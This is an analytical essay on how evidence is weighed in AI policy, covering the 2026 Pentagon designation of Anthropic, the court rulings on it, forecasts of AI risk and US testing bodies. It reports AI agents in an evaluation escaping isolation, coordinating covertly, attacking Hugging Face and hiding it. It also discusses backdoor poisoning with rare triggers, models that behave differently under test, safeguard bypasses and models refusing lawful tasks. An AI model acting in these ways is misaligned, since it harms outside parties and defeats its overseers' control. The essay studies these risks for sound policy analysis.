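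Independent reanalysis can show how much a finding depends on one team's choices. Douglas Campbell, Abel Brodeur and colleagues reanalysed 17 papers from a leading economics journal, using alternative methods that expert reviewers considered at least as valid as the originals. According to Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025), on average only 51% of these tests gave a significant result, ranging from 0% to 93%. Borjas and Breznau recommend combining the work of several teams, but warn in City Journal that this may not remove a bias that most of the teams share. Half of the researchers in the immigration project wanted looser laws, and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

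The case for **opposed analysts** is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. When Banuri and colleagues let their policy professionals discuss a problem with each other, some of their biases seemed to shrink, and Miles and Sunstein found less partisan voting on panels with judges appointed by both parties. Opponents are good at finding weaknesses, as Auspurg and Brüderl did when they noticed the four missing teams, but by then each side had a published result to defend. If the two pairs had agreed on how to classify disciplines before anyone saw the results, they would have had much less to argue about.

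## Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice acted against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because it considered the company's products a security risk. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June the government reportedly used export controls against two new Anthropic models. The official who assessed the risk in March was also negotiating the department's contract with Anthropic, so the department lacked the opposing analysts who would make such a finding easier to trust. Two courts have reviewed the March decision and disagree about it.

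### What each side wanted

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Defence Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two restrictions and dropped most of the others.

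Part of the argument was technical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if it were used for surveillance. Experiments could test both claims, and the department hardly contested them. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he called their concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

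Hegseth's objection was about who decides. He said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department and that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Someone could accept everything Amodei said about Claude's reliability and still think the armed forces should judge when a weapon is ready. Amodei also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. That is a political argument about what the law should forbid, and knowing how Claude works gives Anthropic no special authority on it.

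Anthropic had its own interests in the dispute. A vendor that calls its product unready for a use gives up some revenue, which makes the warning more believable. But Anthropic also builds its reputation on caution. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### From ultimatum to designation

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he will label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits |
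| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the label and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 2 March | Michael completes a four-page memo on the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Hegseth's letter reaches Anthropic. Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract |
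| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second that it was too important to lose. The posts of 27 February were also openly political. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and they did not defend that part of his order.

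### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. If true, this would be a very good reason to remove Claude.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two of its executives, who said that after the company hands the model over, it has no access to it and cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Both witnesses work for Anthropic, but the government offered no evidence to contradict them and stopped making the claim.

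The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by training it to misbehave in ways that testers would miss. This worry is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and that phrase turns up in one prompt in 10 million. Testers who try 10,000 ordinary prompts have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. But any AI developer could poison a model this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the department did not trust Anthropic, and the reason given in the memo was the company's behaviour in negotiations and in the press.

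The memo cited two events in support. According to Michael, Anthropic told the department in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. A commander under attack could not wait for that call. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else.

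A more ordinary risk is that Claude might refuse a lawful task because of how Anthropic trained it. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The department could have measured this risk by giving Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, a few thousand realistic tasks and counting the refusals, but Michael's memo contains no such count.

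### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect military computer systems from attacks through their suppliers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government purchasing more widely. Under the 2018 law, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes, Hegseth determined that:

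1. keeping Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk";
2. removing it was necessary to protect national security;
3. no less intrusive measure was reasonably available;
4. the matter was urgent enough to act immediately.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government on the 2010 law. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government on the 2018 law.

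| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No, because it stated its limits openly | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
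| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic needed notice and a chance to reply first | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision |

The wording explains much of the difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. RedState reports that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but focused on the effect on how Claude works. The majority also found "ample support" for Hegseth's view of the risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith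 Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates.

This reading covers many products, because any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests is changing how it functions. The definition alone therefore no longer distinguishes a saboteur from a cautious supplier, and that distinction has to rest on the other findings, especially the one on less intrusive measures. Lin examined the matching requirement in the 2010 law and found only an unsupported assertion that no milder measure would work. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any alternatives, though the law required them to.

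Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and she warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Republican presidents appointed all three judges on the panel, so party alone does not explain the split.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He grants that national security must not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different model, but it doesn't explain why the department needed a label that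 also restricts what its contractors buy.

### Was it the speech or the contract?

Both courts had to decide whether Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and the evidence points both ways. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the contract term. This supports the D.C. Circuit's conclusion. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also noted that the department had accepted the same usage limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

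In court, the government said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Yet in his ultimatum, Hegseth had offered to drop the designation if Anthropic signed a contract on 27 February. A company willing to sabotage its software would be no safer after signing. The offer makes much more sense if he was worried about refusals and vetoes than about sabotage.

### Where the appeals stand

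The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement, even though Lin has permanently blocked the measures in her case. The government had appealed her March preliminary injunction, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

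On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

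### The designation and the override test

The designation does badly on the test's first question, whether the conclusion was fixed in advance. Hegseth announced the label on a Friday and called his decision final, but Michael didn't finish the risk memo until the following Monday. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael says his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation in 2025. Even if it had, someone who wasn't negotiating the contract could have done this one.

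Whether the department held all suppliers to the same standard depends on which risk it had in mind. It conceded that rival models were just as opaque, so it had no technical reason to fear sabotage from Anthropic alone. If the risk was a vendor limiting lawful uses, the department had a better reason to treat Anthropic differently, since Hegseth said that other vendors had not asked for such limits. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so to apply the same standard, the department would have had to compare how often each model refused its tasks.

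On the third question, Anthropic had 30 days to ask the department to reconsider. But when Anthropic's evidence undermined the claim that the company could shut Claude down, the government gave a different reason for the same conclusion, which suggests the finding did not depend on the evidence.

The designation looks like a case of ideology overriding the evidence if it is read as a finding that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. It can also be read as a refusal to depend on a supplier that sets its own limits, which is an ordinary choice for a buyer and didn't require the department to prove that Claude was dangerous. Lin agreed that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

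A vague worry may be enough to justify the department's switching from Claude to another model, but not its also barring contractors from using Claude on its work, because the ban raises the action threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure in combat would do 1,000 units of harm and switching models would do 5. The department should switch if the chance of failure is above 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. If adding the ban raises the harm from a false alarm to 100, the threshold rises to 100/1,100, or about 9%.

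### The June export-control directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the government reportedly issued an export-control directive, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Access reportedly returned after about 18 days. The government said that users could bypass the models' safeguards and that Anthropic would not fix the problem. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and involved minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models gave similar results.

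Export controls are an awkward way to settle this kind of dispute. They govern who may receive a technology, usually by restricting foreign buyers, and include no general test of whether a product's safeguards work. A company that serves millions of people online may be unable to tell which of them are foreign nationals, so a restriction on some users can easily force it to shut off service for everyone. The main US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review of agency actions. If the June directive rested on that law, Anthropic could not have asked a judge to give it the "hard look" that courts give EPA decisions.

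Both accounts could be true. A bypass may exist and the company may have declined to fix it, yet it may give an attacker almost nothing that other models don't. As with the limits on vehicle emissions, whether to act depends largely on how much of the harm acting would prevent. Suppose the possible harm is 1,000 units and a shutdown would itself do 20 units of harm. If the shutdown would prevent half of the possible harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above 4%. If it would prevent only 2% because attackers could switch to other models, it isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain.

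An independent laboratory could estimate that share without publishing the bypass. It would give the same dangerous tasks to the bypassed model and to other public models, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. Neither side's claims can substitute for this comparison, because Anthropic wanted to sell the models and the government was fighting the company in two courts at the time.

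The override test turns on similar information:

- **The conclusion:** did officials test the models before they decided to act, or afterwards?
- **The standard:** did they try the same tasks on rival models, and would they have restricted those if the results were similar? If rivals had fixed the same flaw when asked and Anthropic had not, treating it differently would be fair.
- **Reopening:** what changed before access returned? A repair by Anthropic would suggest that the government had a definite requirement. If the government relented without one, either new evidence persuaded it or the original finding was weak.

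Access returned in less than three weeks, which shows that the decision was reversible, unlike the 1948 ban on genetics. The reversal does not show which side was right about the flaw.

### Speed, secrecy and the standard of evidence

Officials have good reasons to want a lower standard of evidence for national security. Disclosing evidence may reveal which weapons depend on a model, and publishing a bypass shows others how to do it. People can also die while officials wait. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

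These are reasons to act even when the probability of harm is low, but they do not justify overstating that probability. A secretary may reasonably remove a product because it has a 2% chance of failing in combat. But if he announces that the product is a threat, other agencies and customers will act on a finding that nobody made. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about the government's actions, and many were unsure whether they could safely keep working with it.

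An unpublished standard also cannot be applied evenly. Other companies cannot tell how to meet it, and a judge cannot check whether a rival with the same flaw received the same treatment. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar action without any prior findings or process. Officials may fairly object that publishing the details of a test, such as its threshold, would show attackers exactly how much they can get away with, but that objection does not apply to rules such as who must do the testing or whether all comparable models must be tested.

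Speed and secrecy explain little of what happened in March. The department filed the entire record of its decision on the public docket, so it evidently had little to hide from Anthropic. It also gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. A gradual withdrawal makes sense if a sudden one would disrupt operations, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic might sabotage the software at any moment. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defence. This is not necessarily inconsistent with the department's decision, since a model can be useful for finding software flaws and still be unsuitable for weapons.

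Before the US government labels an organisation a foreign terrorist group, courts normally require it to give notice, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and allow a written reply, unless it can show why it cannot wait. The government can keep classified material secret. Lin thought Anthropic should have had the same opportunity. A written reply would have taken a few days, and Hegseth would have learned before he signed the determination that Anthropic could not switch Claude off.

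## Who weighs the evidence on AI risk for governments

Governments have no agreed way to settle how dangerous advanced AI is, a broader question than Anthropic's disputes with the US government over particular products. People disagree about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues some aim in ways its operators cannot stop, and about misuse, such as how much a model helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They also disagree about how soon these dangers could arrive, which matters because a danger two years away may not leave the time for study that one fifteen years away would.

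About 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. It recorded that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the chance is modest but worth attention because the harm would be so severe.

### Evaluations and forecasts

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it does. Evaluations are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety, because a model that fails to break into a computer during a test might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

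Tests are also much smaller than real-world use, so they can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that performs 10 million tasks a day would misbehave about 30,000 times a day.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps without human prompting, are even harder to test. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor points out that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Testers used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way, which testers will miss unless they examine every step.

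Forecasts cover dangers that nobody can test yet. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a good record of predicting world events) to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Months of debate between the two groups hardly changed anyone's mind.

Researchers' estimates of AI risk are evidently sensitive to how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%. When the question specified that humans would lose control of AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first.

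Forecasters have also misjudged the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but it is much less informative about extinction, since the institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

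### The breach of Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026), the agents also tried to hide what they had done.

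The breach is good evidence that containment can fail and that agents can coordinate without being told to. One of the world's best-funded AI companies ran a test it thought it had sealed, and agents in the test attacked a real company. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them, so a count of published incidents is probably too low.

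The incident METR described is weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were already working on a hacking task that people had set, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. People also found out and stopped them. But part of a common argument for expecting loss of control is that a system pursuing an ordinary goal can do great damage if breaking the rules helps it succeed, and that part no longer depends on thought experiments.

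How far the breach should change someone's mind depends on how likely they already thought a catastrophe was. Suppose the breach was three times as likely in a world heading for a catastrophic loss of control as in a world that is not. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% should move to about 3%, and someone who thought it was 20% should move to about 43%. The same evidence therefore widens the gap between them from 19 percentage points to 40. A sceptic who thinks badly secured software makes such accidents equally likely in either world has no reason to move.

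### How much evidence to wait for

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for more evidence may leave governments unprepared when the danger arrives, especially if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps. These are the false alarm and the missed hazard of the threshold formula, with the added problem that the evidence may come too late to use.

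California has gone furthest in trying to settle who should weigh the evidence. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, partly because he thought it wasn't based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then asked a group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that evidence includes sound predictions as well as harm that has already happened, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The group recommended that developers disclose more, that outsiders test models, and that the state collect incident reports. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious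 incidents to the state.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that AI researchers were too divided to give governments clear advice. They wanted researchers to build consensus by studying how much risk AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and by agreeing in advance which findings should lead to which policies. Agreeing in advance is the most valuable part, because both sides would have to name a result that would change their minds. But it would take time, and if a government promised to wait for consensus, either side could delay the rules by continuing to disagree.

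*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, compares demands for strong evidence before any regulation with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research whenever someone proposed a rule. The paper also argues that the available evidence is biased, because AI companies hold most of it and choose what to disclose, and because harms with a precedent are easier to measure than harms without one. It therefore recommends that the first rules produce evidence, and it lists 15 such measures, including registering models and protecting whistleblowers.

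The tobacco comparison is limited because the tobacco companies were disputing a finding. By the 1950s, researchers had good studies linking smoking to cancer. There is no comparable finding about loss of control, so someone who asks for evidence may simply want to see some. But the practical proposal doesn't depend on the comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious hazard is 5%, that missing it would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that strict regulation would waste 100 units if the hazard is not real.

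| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Strict regulation now | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| No regulation | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Reporting rule that costs 5 and gives a warning in time in half the cases where the hazard is real | 5 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 30 |

A sceptic who rejects strict regulation on these numbers should still want the reporting rule, provided the warning arrives in time. If the rule gave useful warning in only 5% of those cases, it would cost 52.5, and doing nothing would be slightly better. People therefore have reason to find reporting rules sufficient if they expect slow progress, and inadequate if they expect sudden jumps in ability.

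### What the sceptics argue

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many similar houses have burned. There are no similar past events for extinction by AI, and no well-tested theory from which to calculate its probability. The estimates therefore rest on individual judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster who says 1% is better than one who says 10%.

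*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that powerful inventions usually spread slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If hospitals and banks adopt AI at a similar speed, there will be time to find and correct problems, and it makes more sense to strengthen defences against many kinds of accident than to restrict AI itself. The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this view because the agents caused harm before anyone had deployed them. But it also supports the case for stronger defences, since better ones at Hugging Face would have helped whatever the agents were doing.

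Restricting AI also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical discoveries. The Trump administration's main argument is about China. Formosa Deportiva's *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force* quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high" because adversaries would then pose more danger. This argument about risk could be right, but it assumes that the main danger comes from who holds the technology. If the main danger is that nobody can control it, being first helps only if whoever is first uses the lead to be careful.

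Some sceptics think warnings about AI risk serve the companies that give them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economics behind this is sound, since an audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if big companies want regulation to keep out small ones. Exempting small developers from a law's heaviest duties, as SB 53 does, also answers much of the objection.

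Others consider the warnings ideological. Philanthropists connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about human extinction, have paid for a good deal of the research and policy work on AI risk. Researchers who depend on that money have a reason to find danger. Some people who dismiss the warnings are ideological too. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has billions of dollars in technology companies, listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). These motives don't make either side's claims false, but some people on each side would struggle to name a test result that would change their position.

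### The US testing centre

A government testing laboratory could narrow some of these disputes. The US has one in the Commerce Department, but it has changed its name twice and its director more than twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
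| April 2026 | The department hires a director and fires him within days. Chris Fall takes over |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and Arvind Raman becomes acting director |
| August 2026 | Congress asks why the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to move three senior officials there from the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

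The department gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express). His departure left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also runs the institute that CAISSI belongs to, so he leads CAISSI part-time.

The centre's scientists test unreleased models from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The centre describes its work as measuring "demonstrable risks", which in effect sets a standard of evidence. This standard works well for misuse, because testers can measure whether a model explains how to make a toxin, but poorly for loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate the most serious version of that risk beforehand.

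The centre has $10 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would establish it permanently in law and give it $20 million. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for it. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, agreed that the centre needs more money, partly because the people it wants to hire can earn much more at the companies it tests.

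In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The results may well be right, and other laboratories can repeat such tests. But a government that publishes unflattering results about foreign models and stops reporting on its own country's models invites suspicion of a double standard.

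### Moving the testers closer to the president

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decision-makers. Two former officials told Associated Press that by November the White House had informally asked the centre's staff to report to one of its offices.

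There is a reasonable defence of this. An independent laboratory can't protect anyone if nobody listens to it, and a small division with no permanent director is easy to ignore. White House officials might get the centre more money and take its warnings to the president in time for him to act. The centre needs such help because it does not lead the work on a framework for releasing frontier models. The executive order Trump signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives that role to the Treasury, the War Department through the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency.

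Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the AI companies. No one has produced an example, but no outsider could while the centre publishes nothing. Scholars identified the EPA's formaldehyde memorandum in the 1980s as a distortion because they could compare it with the earlier recommendation. Influence gained through personal access is also fragile. The White House replaced Cairncross later in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, has run cybersecurity for large companies.

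Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a testing body can be part of the government and still publish its work. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no power to block a model, and depends on companies for voluntary access. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a legitimate political choice about which questions the institute should study.

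The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, and it uses some of it to report results that neither camp would choose. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tried. For one kind of biological misuse, this took 10 minutes of work on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. A reader who distrusts the institute can at least ask how it got those figures. If CAISI published its methods and results on a fixed schedule, it would matter much less which office its staff report to.

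### "A hoax", an accord and a task force

In mid-September 2026, Trump told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that robots and AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also said that "we have to be careful", but that this was no reason to stop an industry. A president may decide how much risk justifies stopping an industry, but calling the risk a hoax is a factual claim about a matter experts dispute, and he offered no evidence for it. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was milder, calling AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful.

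The Trump administration nevertheless started to act on the risk. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to a voluntary accord. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says that companies review the risks of their own systems, outside auditors and evaluators examine them, and each company's board independently reviews the auditors' reports. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

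CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December at which officials and the companies set dates.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

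The controls address exactly what went wrong at Hugging Face, and a firm date is better than a general promise. But the deadlines are in an odd order. Each company hires its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check, and its board reviews compliance by the day the standards are due. The companies also write their own standards, so two of them could pass their audits while tolerating very different risks.

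Clayton has compared this approach to the way banks developed their risk models with regulators. Financial audits work reasonably well because companies follow common accounting rules and a public board inspects the auditors, who can lose their livelihood for approving false accounts. The accord has no equivalent so far. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, and AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

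Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The first two are lawyers and the others came from the technology business. They are probably better qualified to decide how much risk the country should accept than to judge whether an evaluation was sound. Michael, who wrote the supply-chain memo against Anthropic, now helps oversee an accord the company has signed.

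The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should take for them, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the work began in mid-October, so the report should appear around mid-February 2027. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force decided to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the Force planned ways for companies to warn the government about breaches, and did not discuss new laws or rules.

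The commission partly separates the facts from the policy, as the science court would have done, but its value will depend on who does the work. Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, now serves on the president's technology council. A balanced panel would include someone who shares his opinion, and the law on advisory committees requires balance. But a study written mostly by people who had invested in AI companies would persuade few people who did not already agree with it. Trump had also announced his own conclusion a month before anyone asked the council for one. If the study finds that loss of control is a serious possibility, the administration's response will show whether it is willing to reconsider in light of contrary evidence.

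In November the Force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI without fear of being sued. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in early December. The administration had still not announced that it would require companies to report attacks, and they have less reason to volunteer incidents that would embarrass them.

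### The audit law in Illinois

Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which differs from the voluntary federal accord mainly in being mandatory. A company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient, for example when a rival is about to release a better model and an auditor wants another month. A legal duty removes that option for every company it covers, which also protects careful companies from losing business to less careful competitors.

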